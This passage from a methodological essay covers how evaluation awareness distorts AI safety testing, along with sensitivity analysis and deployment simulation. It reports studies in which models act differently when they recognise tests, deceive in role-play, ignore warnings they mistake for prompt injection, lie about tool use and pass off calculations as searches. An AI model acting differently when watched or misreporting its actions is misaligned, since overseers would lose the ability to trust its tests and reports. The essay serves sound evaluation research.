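The analyst would report a Γ of about 1.7, the value at which the p-value reaches 0.05. The result would remain significant if hidden features changed the odds of treatment by any factor below 1.7, however strongly those features predicted failure. According to Rosenbaum's software manual, a feature that changes the odds of treatment by exactly Γ must have an infinitely strong association with the outcome to raise the p-value this far. If the feature is equally strongly associated with treatment and outcome, each association has to be an odds ratio of about 3.1.

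Adding pairs raises the reported value only up to a limit, because a larger study reduces chance error but not hidden bias. If the proportions stayed the same, the value would be about 3.0 with 4,000 pairs and could never exceed 23 / 6 = 3.83. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) argues that large observational studies are, in one sense, more susceptible to unmeasured bias than small ones.

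Reported values vary widely. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, a study of whether people copy their companions' purchases, found values from 1.43 for a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for a condiment with lunch. In the hidden-cue example, the odds that a prompt came from production are 171 times as high without the tidy folder as with it, far above all of these values.

Γ measures how much hidden bias a result could withstand. A study can have a high Γ and still contain more bias than that, so *The Contribution of the Internet to Promoting Mental Health for Older Adults* is wrong to treat a Γ of 2 as the threshold for calling a study free of hidden bias.

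### The marginal sensitivity model for weights

Reweighting forms no pairs, so it needs a different model. Tan proposed the marginal sensitivity model in 2006, and *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) introduced a fast way to use it. Let e(x, u) be the propensity score an analyst would get by also recording the hidden features u. The model assumes that the odds from e(x, u) differ from those from the ordinary score e(x) by at most a factor of Λ (lambda). Importance weights are proportional to these odds, so if a prompt's weight computed from e(x) is w, its correct weight must lie between w / Λ and Λw.

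In the hidden-cue example, every calculated weight is 1. If Λ is 2, the correct weights lie between 0.5 and 2. They must still average 1, because hidden features only shift weight among prompts with the same measured covariates. The forecast is highest, at 3%, when every failing prompt counts double, and lowest, at 0.75%, when each counts half. The production rate therefore lies in this range, apart from sampling error, if no hidden feature makes any weight wrong by more than a factor of two. To reach the true rate of 5.75%, failing prompts would need an average weight of 3.83, so Λ would have to be at least 3.83.

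Zhao and colleagues' method doesn't require a linear model of how the hidden features act, and it can find the highest and lowest estimates in time proportional to the sample size. To allow for sampling error, the analyst repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data. The 2.5th percentile of the lowest estimates and the 97.5th percentile of the highest estimates form a 95% interval.

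The fast calculation divides by the total weight but doesn't require the weights to average 1 within each kind of prompt, so its range can be too wide. With Λ at 2, it could double the weight of every failure and halve the weight of every success. The range for the example would then be 0.38% to 5.7%. The upper end almost reaches the true production rate, but no hidden feature within the limit could raise the rate above 3%.

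Γ and Λ are not interchangeable, because Γ compares two prompts with each other and Λ compares one prompt with the average for its covariates. Ye and Zhao show that a Γ of 4 allows at least as much confounding as a Λ of 2 and no more than a Λ of 4. In the three-type worked example, a Λ of 1.29 would be enough to raise the forecast from 1.54% to the observed 1.98%.

### Benchmarking against measured features

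To help judge the required strength, VanderWeele and Ding suggest comparing it with the corresponding figure for each measured covariate, calculated as if the analyst had left that covariate out. In the three-type example, leaving out prompt type would raise the evaluation rate from 1.54% to 7.7%, a factor of 5. A hidden feature could explain the remaining gap by changing the rate by a factor of only 1.29, so it could be much weaker than prompt type.

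Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) developed a version of this comparison for linear regression. Their robustness value is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden confounder would have to explain in both the treatment and the outcome to remove an estimated effect. With equal numbers of production and evaluation prompts, the robustness value for the gap between 5.75% and 1.5% is about 11%. An analyst can ask whether a hidden feature as strong as length or topic, or twice as strong, would be enough to remove the gap. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) describes a later extension that doesn't assume a linear outcome model.

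Benchmarking a hidden cue against measured features is misleading when the cue is unlike any of them. The tidy folder explains 72% of the variation in where prompts come from, and the measured features may all explain far less. The folder explains only 0.5% of the remaining variation in failure, far below the robustness value of 11%, yet it accounts for the entire gap. If dropping length, language or topic from the hidden-cue analysis changed the ratio by no more than 10%, the analyst could truthfully report that a hidden feature would have to be far stronger than any measured one, and this would falsely reassure readers.

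Comparing a hidden cue with a recorded feature is more informative when the two are similar. An analyst worried about signs of artificial wording could leave a recorded feature such as exam format out of the adjustment and see how much the estimate changes. The analyst would still have to argue that the unrecorded signs are no stronger than the recorded one.

### Negative controls

An analyst can check for hidden confounding with a negative control, a behaviour that the suspected confounder would change but awareness of a test should not. The analyst compares how often this behaviour occurs in the weighted evaluation set and in production. A gap suggests that the two sets still contain different kinds of request.

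One candidate for prompts is how often the model misreads a detail the user supplied, such as by miscopying a date or account number. Long, messy requests probably cause more of these slips, and a model that recognises a test has no obvious reason to make them deliberately. Suppose that after weighting, slips occur in 2% of evaluation prompts and 3% of production prompts. The weighting has then probably failed to balance messiness. If messiness raised the main failure rate by the same factor, 1.5, correcting for it would reduce the ratio from 3.83 to 2.56, but messiness may not affect both rates equally.

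This control could mislead in either direction. A model that recognises a test may check its work more carefully and make fewer slips, which would create a gap even between identical requests. A similar problem arose in the dispute over smoking. In the figures Ye and Zhao reproduce, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 24 times the rate of non-smokers, and of coronary thrombosis at 1.42 times the rate. Joseph Berkson, a critic of the smoking studies, questioned them because the association was not specific to lung cancer. Someone who had used heart disease as a negative control would have suspected confounding, although smoking causes heart disease too.

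Equal slip rates would not guarantee comparability either. Copying errors may depend on a prompt's length and messiness but not on whether the user sincerely needs help or is trying to provoke a harmful answer. A difference in sincerity could then distort the main comparison without affecting the control.

An analyst can also keep the outcome and replace the treatment. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* examined whether shingles vaccination was associated with dementia, then repeated the analysis with influenza vaccination to look for remaining confounding. If people who accept vaccines are healthier in general, both vaccines may appear protective. For prompts, the analyst could apply the same weighting to two sources of real traffic, such as two applications that use the same model, and compare their failure rates. Neither source is a test, so a gap would suggest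 that the measured covariates miss something important. But the applications may have different system prompts or tools, which could produce a gap even if the weighting had made the requests comparable.

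## What did studies find when they compared similar requests in tests and in use?

In the closest published study, Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in a safety evaluation and in production. According to Infobae, the evaluation tests whether models respect warnings, and the production cases come from anonymised Codex logs.

The researchers define the gap as the difference between a model's performance on the evaluation and on production decisions "that test a comparable distinction". The evaluation and production cases therefore need only involve the same type of decision, which is much looser than requiring them to match in topic, length and wording. Models did worse in the evaluation, which OpenAI calls somewhat surprising because one might expect them to behave better when they recognise a test.

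### How loose matching could produce the gap

The models may have done worse in the evaluation because its warnings were harder to respect. Evaluators have reason to write warnings that keep an agent from finishing its task if it obeys them, whereas many real warnings can be obeyed with little effort. If agents respected hard warnings 40 percentage points less often than easy ones, in both tests and production, hard warnings would have to be only 26 points more common in the evaluation to produce the smallest of the six gaps, 10.2 points. They would have to be 94 points more common to produce the largest gap, 37.4 points. That would require nearly every test warning to be hard and nearly every real one to be easy.

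Six gaps in the same direction are weaker evidence than they would be if the models were independent. If the gaps were independent and each were equally likely to go either way, all six would agree in only one study out of 32. But all six models faced the same evaluation, and unusually hard warnings would lower every model's score.

Difficulty explains the spread between models less easily. If the harder warnings changed every model's gap by the same number of points, they would not explain the 27.2-point difference between the largest and smallest gaps. But hard warnings may affect some models more than others, and the models may have worked on different tasks for different users.

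The way researchers find production cases can also affect the gap. Suppose agents met 100 warnings and respected 70, and researchers search the logs for cases where the agent mentioned the warning. If the search finds all 70 cases in which the agent respected the warning but only 20 of the 30 in which it ignored it, the measured success rate is 70 / 90, or 78%, instead of 70%. More generally, OpenAI notes that production monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action make it hard to know what the model would have done without them.

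### What the models thought the test was for

Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the gap depends on what a model believes the evaluation is testing. Infobae reports that the models' reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of production cases. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it inferred the opposite aim, resisting prompt injection, and 46.1% overall.

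Prompt injection means planting malicious instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a file. A model should ignore such instructions, so one that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction may ignore the warning and fail the test.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an observational comparison, because the models formed their own guesses. Suppose some warnings are clear and others look suspicious, and that models respect 75% of the clear ones and 15% of the suspicious ones, whatever they guess about the test's purpose. If 77% of the correct guesses and 13% of the opposite guesses came from runs with clear warnings, we would see almost exactly the reported success rates even though the guesses had no effect. A hidden feature would need a fairly strong effect to produce this result, since the failure rate doubles between the two groups and the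 E-value is 3.4, but how suspicious a warning looks could easily have an effect that strong. A model might also decide to ignore a warning first and only then form a guess about the test that justifies the decision.

Hsu and Arnesen got better evidence when they told the model the test's objective themselves, because differences between warnings can't easily explain why stating it correctly raised success and stating it wrongly lowered it. However, telling a model that a test is about respecting warnings also reminds it to respect them. Researchers could separate the two influences by giving the same reminder without mentioning a test.

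Merely telling models about the evaluation produced no significant change, but this is weakened as evidence against an effect of awareness because most runs already mentioned an evaluation unprompted. If the written reasoning captures every case of awareness, telling the models could have made them newly aware in only 16 to 43% of runs. A 20-point effect in those runs would appear as only 3 to 9 points overall. Models can also recognise a test without writing it down, which would shrink the overall effect further.

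Wrong guesses probably don't fully explain the largest gap (37.4 percentage points) either. If guessing the correct aim instead of the opposite one raises the chance of success by 38.5 points, a model would have to guess the opposite aim in 97% of its test runs to produce that gap. But no model mentioned an evaluation in more than 83.7% of its test runs. This calculation is rough because it applies the pooled success rates to every model.

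### Whether the test still ranks models correctly

OpenAI reports that models with better evaluation scores still tended to do better in production, and infers that the evaluation is still useful for comparing models. This pattern is very uncertain because it comes from only six models. With that few, even a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets of scores would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98.

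The unequal gaps could also reverse the order of two models. A model that succeeds 50% of the time in the test and has a gap of 10.2 points would succeed 60.2% of the time in production, while one that succeeds 40% of the time in the test and has a gap of 37.4 points would succeed 77.4% of the time. So an evaluation can rank models fairly well overall and still mislead a developer choosing between two of them.

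A shared ranking may also not be specific to this evaluation. If the better models are better at most things, many other tests would rank them similarly.

### Changing one clause

The pilot by Burnat and Davidson avoids the problem of making requests comparable by keeping each task the same and changing only the clause that frames it as a safety evaluation, a live user's message or a standalone request. They tested five instruction-tuned models and the base version of one of them, which had not received the further training to follow instructions.

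The table gives the change in refusal rate, in percentage points. The column on the right is the sum of the other two.

| Model | Evaluation minus live user | Live user minus standalone | Evaluation minus standalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-Instruct (7B) | +4.3 | +7.5 | +11.8 |
| OLMo-3 base (7B) | −10.7 | +10.7 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 (24B) | −15.0 | +11.4 | −3.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | −8.9 | +5.7 | −3.2 |
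| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 | +24.6 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 | +3.9 | −3.2 |

Burnat and Davidson emphasise the comparison between requests framed as an evaluation and requests framed as coming from a live user. OLMo-3-Instruct was the only model that refused more often in the evaluation frame, which they attribute to its particular training. But much of the contrast comes from the live-user clause, which raised refusals in every model. Real users rarely say that they are live users, so the request without either clause may represent production better. Compared with that baseline, the evaluation clause changed the refusal rate of the other four instruction-tuned models by 5 points or less, and Llama-3.1-8B now refused more often in the evaluation frame, not less.

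OLMo-3-Instruct refused 47.5% of standalone requests and 59.3% of requests in the evaluation frame, but its harmful answers fell only from 6.4% to 3.6%. Most of the additional refusals replaced responses in which the model continued the prompt with formatting instructions instead of answering it. Those responses fell from 45.0% to 36.8%.

Harmful answers were also concentrated in a few tasks, and a single task accounted for 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48. Still, the evaluation frame produced fewer harmful answers than the live-user frame on six tasks and more on none.

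The results also depended on which model judged the responses. With the main judge, the effect of the evaluation frame on harmful answers differed significantly between OLMo-3-Instruct and three of the other four instruction-tuned models. With a second judge, only the difference from Llama-3.1-8B remained significant. The main judge scored whether a response helped with a harmful request, while the second checked for unsafe material and sometimes classified a refusal as unsafe because it named the dangerous subject. Even when the requests are identical, an analyst therefore has to define failure carefully and apply the same definition in tests and in production.

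Burnat and Davidson call the experiment a pilot and plan a version with 480 tasks. They have also postponed comparing the effect of changing the frame with that of paraphrasing the task, so the pilot doesn't establish that framing matters more than ordinary rewording.

### Separating a test from monitoring

A clause about an "internal safety evaluation" mentions both a test and safety, and either could make a model more cautious. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these influences. They gave four models 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, each under five conditions, and collected 47,880 responses. In the baseline, they told the model only that it was a helpful AI assistant. In the other conditions, they added a note in the language of the request.

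The table shows how much each note changed the refusal rate, in percentage points, averaged over all models and languages.

| Added note | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged to improve the service | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and an AI safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A configuration tag marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A plain statement announces a scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

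The plain statement raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and the increase was statistically significant in 23. An AI judge labelled the responses without seeing the model, the language or the note. On a sample of 7,200 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of a second judge. They also agreed closely with a native speaker's labels in four of the Indian languages, but less so in Telugu, where a few prompts caused most of the disagreements.

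Both notes about logging say that someone records the responses, but only one mentions a safety team. Their results differ by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7). Garg and colleagues treat this difference as the effect of evaluation separate from monitoring. But the note that mentions the team also says it checks compliance with usage policies, which draws attention to the rules. Companies can review real conversations for the same reason, so the note doesn't necessarily describe a test. A note announcing a scored evaluation of writing style would help show whether the word "evaluation" matters when nothing draws attention to safety.

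The effect also varied with language. The plain statement raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English, which made the refusal rates about equal. If a model recognises a multilingual safety test, the test may hide a difference between languages that exists in ordinary use. An analyst who measured the effect only in English could not safely apply the result to traffic in Hindi or Tamil, even after correcting for topic and length.

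The averages also don't show that some refusal rates had little room to rise when the note was added. Gemma-3-27B already refused 91.5% of harmful requests in Telugu and 93.0% in Kannada at baseline. The researchers also switched off the reasoning mode of two of the models, so the results may not apply to models that reason about a test's purpose.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to make test prompts look more like real use, a subtler cue than announcing a test. They had a language model rewrite each of 371 role-playing scenarios seven times in a more conversational style. A probe trained on another model's activations scored how much each rewrite resembled deployment. The researchers kept the highest-scoring rewrite, or the original if no rewrite improved on it. They then gave the original and selected versions to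 six models and used other language models to classify each response as honest, deceptive or a refusal.

On average, rewriting reduced deceptive responses by 25.5 percentage points and increased honest responses and refusals by about 13 points each. The reduction ranged from 39.1 points for Llama 3.3 70B to a statistically insignificant 2.7 points for the smaller GPT-OSS model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to deceive when they perceive that they are being tested.

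A change in the task could also explain these results. In one original scenario, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a rival named Emily, and a colleague asks whether Emily has been missing deadlines. In the rewritten version, a user who is competing with Emily asks what to tell the colleague to make her look bad. The rewrite changes the model's task from playing a liar to deciding whether to help someone else deceive. A model could reasonably play a dishonest character and still refuse to help a real person damage a co-worker's reputation.

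Xiong and colleagues checked every rewrite by hand and judged that it kept the original intent. But a rewrite can preserve a character's intention and still change the decision the model faces. The probe classified only 26.4% of prompts as resembling deployment after rewriting, up from 14.8% before. Scores rose throughout the set, so these percentages don't capture the whole change. Still, nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts resembled tests, so it is hard to attribute such a large drop in deception to realism alone.

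As a control, the researchers altered sentences at random and found that this hardly changed the probe's classifications. A more informative control would turn the role-play into a request for advice but still make it look like a test. If deception fell just as much, the change of task would be the more likely explanation.

### From a chosen cue to a real evaluation

Each of these experiments estimates the effect of a change the researchers chose, on requests they also chose. Burnat and Davidson changed an explicit statement about the setting, as did Garg and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues changed the style of the prompt and probably part of the task. The context effect τ instead compares production requests in real use with the same requests in a real evaluation. A real evaluation may never include a statement that it is a test, and a model may recognise it from an exam-style question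 or a file name.

An explicit announcement could have a larger effect than these natural cues because it is hard to miss, or a smaller one because the baseline requests may already look like tests. For example, one of Burnat and Davidson's tasks tells the model to pretend that safety policies don't apply and to explain how to build an explosive. A model may treat that request as a test whichever clause precedes it, in which case the evaluation clause would have little effect.

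Models may do whatever a test appears to reward, which would explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The models that Garg and colleagues tested refused more when a note mentioned safety, those that suspected prompt injection ignored warnings, and those cast as dishonest characters lied. But this explanation was made after the results were known, and it doesn't account for all of them. The clause about a safety evaluation slightly lowered refusals in three of the instruction-tuned models that Burnat and Davidson tested, compared with a standalone request. These decreases could be noise, since the pilot had only 20 tasks.

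Since the effect can go in either direction, knowing how often a model recognises a test isn't enough to correct a failure rate. Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score this high means that a judge, working from readouts of the model's internal state, linked awareness of a test to a particular choice. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

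### How close these studies come to propensity-score matching

The three experiments don't need a propensity score, because each compares versions of the same request. Hsu and Arnesen's study compares one set of requests with a different set, so a score could improve the comparison. Neither OpenAI's summary of the study nor Infobae's account mentions one.

The probe that Xiong and colleagues used is similar to a propensity score in that it scores each prompt by how much it resembles deployment. But they used the scores to select rewrites, not to pair test prompts with production prompts. The scores also aren't calibrated probabilities that a prompt came from a particular product's traffic, so an analyst couldn't convert them directly into importance weights.

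To match the cases about warnings more closely, an analyst could record who issued each warning, where it appeared, how much work the agent would lose by obeying it, and whether the user had authorised the action. All of these describe the situation before the agent decides. The analyst would fit a separate propensity model for each language model, because their production cases may differ. If the evaluation contained very few warnings that the agent could obey without losing much work, the propensity scores would show the lack of overlap, and the comparison would have to leave out many of the routine warnings in production.

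## When is it better to rerun production conversations than to reweight evaluation prompts?

A developer that keeps logs of real conversations can avoid most of this matching by having the new model continue those conversations. OpenAI published its version of this method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. Williams and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything up to and including each chosen message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
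2. Have the new model write the next response, in an environment as close to the live product as possible.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour, then have an automated grader apply it to every response. The share of responses that show the misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
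5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results.

The prefixes already occur in the same proportions as in production, so every importance weight is 1 and weighting doesn't reduce precision. Because the requests are real, their unrecorded features can't cause hidden confounding either. Rerunning is therefore the better choice for a forecast whenever the developer has recent logs and can reproduce the live product closely.

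The forecast can still be wrong if traffic changes before the release or if the model behaves differently in the simulated environment. The prefixes also contain the older model's replies, which the new model might have written differently. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one response per conversation, because simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

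### How accurate the forecasts were

The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. With nine categories and three releases, there were 27 cases in which to forecast whether the rate of misbehaviour would rise or fall.

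| Size of the actual change | Direction right, Deployment Simulation | Direction right, Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation did much better on large changes, but before a release a developer knows only how large a change it forecasts, not how large the actual change will be. Going by the published rates, the simulation forecast at least a 1.5-fold change in 12 cases and got the direction right in ten of them.

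Three of the baseline's six errors on large changes concern extremist content. None of the models produced such content in response to the Challenging Prompts, so the baseline could not predict whether it would become more or less common, and the study counts this as an error. On the other large changes, the simulation predicts the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the baseline in 7 of 10.

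OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 turns, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the previous model's rates.

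A forecaster could simply assume that each rate will stay the same. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption for GPT-5.4, and they found no support for it (p = 0.66). The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The score measures how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were correct, so common kinds of misbehaviour and large errors influence it most. Three categories had the largest influence:

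| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It was very inaccurate on fabricated facts, and without that category its average score would have been better than the baseline's. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model passes off browser calculations as searches. The predicted rate was 21 times too low, and the simulation predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

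The simulation did better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this result is not confirmatory. They improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes, and they corrected an error in the baseline after looking. The forecasts they registered before the release gave p = 0.13.

### Why the largest errors came from the environment

Let r(A → B) be the misbehaviour rate when model A continues conversations from model B's deployment, and r(A) the actual rate after model A's release. The ratio of forecast to outcome for GPT-5.4 then splits into two factors:

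r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first factor measures the environment error by comparing GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in production on the same population of requests. The second factor measures the prefix error by keeping the model and the simulation fixed and changing only which deployment the prefixes come from. The two errors can partly cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older prefixes raise it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the true rate.

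With a perfect environment, Williams and colleagues' largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must have lowered the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold. They suspect this happened mainly because they generated responses with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed the mismatch, but the study includes no new forecast to test the explanation.

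Importance weights can't correct an environment error, because they change how much each response counts without changing the response. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 turns ask for arithmetic, and the model hacks the calculator in 35% of them in production but only 2% in the simulation. To match the production total, an analyst would have to count each arithmetic request about 18 times. This would misstate the mix of traffic and distort the forecasts for every other kind of misbehaviour.

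Before a release, a developer can still measure the current model's environment error and assume the new model's will be similar. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 37.6 of every 100,000 turns, compared with 56.0 in production. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by 56.0 / 37.6 gives 54.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. But based on the published rates, the same correction would have improved only four of the nine forecasts for disallowed content, so the environment error isn't reliably similar from one model to the next.

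When it does carry over, it cancels out of a comparison between two simulated rates. This may be why the simulation forecast the direction of large changes better than it forecast exact rates.

Weighting older conversations to resemble newer ones in topic or length could reduce the prefix error. However, the new model's traffic doesn't exist before its release. The best available substitute is the current model's latest traffic, which a developer can sample directly.

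### Whether models notice the simulation

When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.12% of the simulated ones and 5.38% of the production ones as tests. In its reasoning, it explicitly mentioned an alignment evaluation in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of production ones. Using real requests therefore seems to remove most of the cues that let a model recognise conventional tests.

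These similar rates don't prove that a model can't distinguish the simulation from production. The detector was asked whether each conversation was a test, not whether it was simulated or real. A model could label 5% of both sets as tests and still behave differently in the simulation because, for example, a search tool returned odd results.

Williams and colleagues made a direct comparison for coding agents, whose work can involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, so they had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, the codebase as it was at the time of the session, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only access to network services.

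A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell which of two continuations was real and which was simulated. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI also reports that when GPT-5.4 continued its own coding sessions, its misbehaviour rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. This second check is more important because forecasting depends more on realistic behaviour than on realistic-looking tool responses.

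The test used only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and a stronger discriminator might still find differences. OpenAI cautioned in December 2026 that inconsistent simulated tool responses can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial and influence its behaviour, even when the task comes from real use. OpenAI expects models to get better at spotting these inconsistencies. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The reassuring figures for GPT-5.2 may therefore not apply to newer models.

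### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside evaluators usually can't see private logs, but they can have a model continue public conversations. WildChat contains a million conversations, collected from April 2023 to May 2024 from people who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the WildChat responses were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

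*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a similar analysis that also included o3 and GPT-5, so its figures aren't directly comparable. In that analysis, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Forecasts for six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. A few extreme forecasts probably make this ratio so large, because forecasts across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, were off by a factor of only 3.6 on average.

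Reweighting might improve the WildChat forecasts, though neither study tried it. About 67% of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll sampled have at most two user turns. If only 40% of production conversations were that short, short conversations would get a weight of 0.6 and longer ones 1.8, and the effective sample size would still be about 75,000 out of 100,000. The evaluator would need to know production's mix of lengths and topics, but a company could publish that mix without releasing any conversations.

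Even perfect weights would only make WildChat equivalent to recent traffic, which gave an average error of 1.75 times, so we can't expect reweighting to bring WildChat's average error of 2.44 times much below that. In practice, the weights would miss unrecorded differences. For example, people who agreed to publish their conversations may have avoided sensitive subjects or described them less frankly. Weighting by topic would correct for how often those subjects come up, but not for how frankly people described them.

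Reweighting WildChat also can't add the long sessions with many tool calls that it largely lacks. But some tool-related failures don't require a long session. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often on WildChat as in production, presumably because a model with a browser can misuse it even in a short chat.

An outsider may also face a larger environment error than these studies suggest. Sheahan and Carroll generated the WildChat responses with the full set of safety systems used in OpenAI's deployed product. An evaluator with only public API access may get different system prompts, filters or tools.

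Comparing models may require less precision than forecasting rates. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their responses to 10,000 WildChat prompts misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll caution that both methods may measure general quality instead of the serious misbehaviour that Petri targets. But if models keep the same order on such different prompts, reweighting would probably change the ranking very little.

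### Oversampling likely failures with known probabilities

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Williams and colleagues suggest, as future work, deliberately sampling more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting for the resulting bias. Suppose the logs contain N conversations and the analyst selects conversation i with a known probability πᵢ. The estimated failure rate is

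R̂ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the selected conversations. A conversation with a selection probability of 0.01 enters one sample in 100 on average and then counts 100 times, so on average it counts once. This correction is called inverse-probability weighting.

Suppose a developer has ten million logged conversations and can rerun 100,000. If it reran all ten million, the new model would fail on 120, or 1.2 per 100,000. A classifier flags 100,000 conversations as risky, and these contain 118 of the 120 failures. The developer reruns half of the flagged conversations and gives each failure among them a weight of 2. It also reruns 50,000 of the other 9.9 million and gives each failure among those a weight of 198.

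| Sampling method | Expected failures found | Standard error of the rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.2 | 1.09 |
| Oversampling, classifier catches 118 of 120 failures | 59 | 0.23 |
| Oversampling, classifier catches 100 of 120 failures | 50 | 0.64 |

Without weights, the 59 failures in 100,000 reruns would give an estimated rate about 50 times too high. With weights, the expected estimate is 1.2 per 100,000 for every method in the table. A worse classifier makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. The noise comes from the failures it misses, each of which has a small chance of entering the sample with a weight of 198.

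Estimated weights don't have this protection, because a poorly calibrated classifier makes the weights wrong. For reruns, the analyst uses the classifier only to choose which conversations to oversample, and sets the selection probabilities. An unrecorded cue can't bias the selection either, because the developer picks at random among conversations with the same πᵢ. Giving every conversation a selection probability above zero also guarantees overlap.

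Even if the developer knows the probability of sampling each conversation, the sample represents only the logs it came from. Knowing these probabilities doesn't correct for later changes in traffic or for an unrealistic environment.

OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) may be related. OpenAI describes it in one sentence on its research blog as combining logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". OpenAI doesn't mention selection probabilities or weights there, so we can't tell whether LASER works like the example. If LASER takes only the conversations with the highest scores, it can find failures efficiently but can't estimate how common they are. If it selects at random and updates the probabilities after each round, inverse-probability weights remain valid as long as OpenAI records every probability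 and none is zero.

A model may fail so rarely on a given prompt that a few reruns produce no failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce a behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to the much larger number of prompts in deployment. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30 Fewer Rollouts* measures failures in a less safe variant of the model and extrapolates to the original, but warns that the relationship it relies on is empirical and may not hold elsewhere. These methods can account for failures that ordinary reruns miss, but they rely on assumptions that are hard to check when the failures are so rare.

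### Who still needs to reweight

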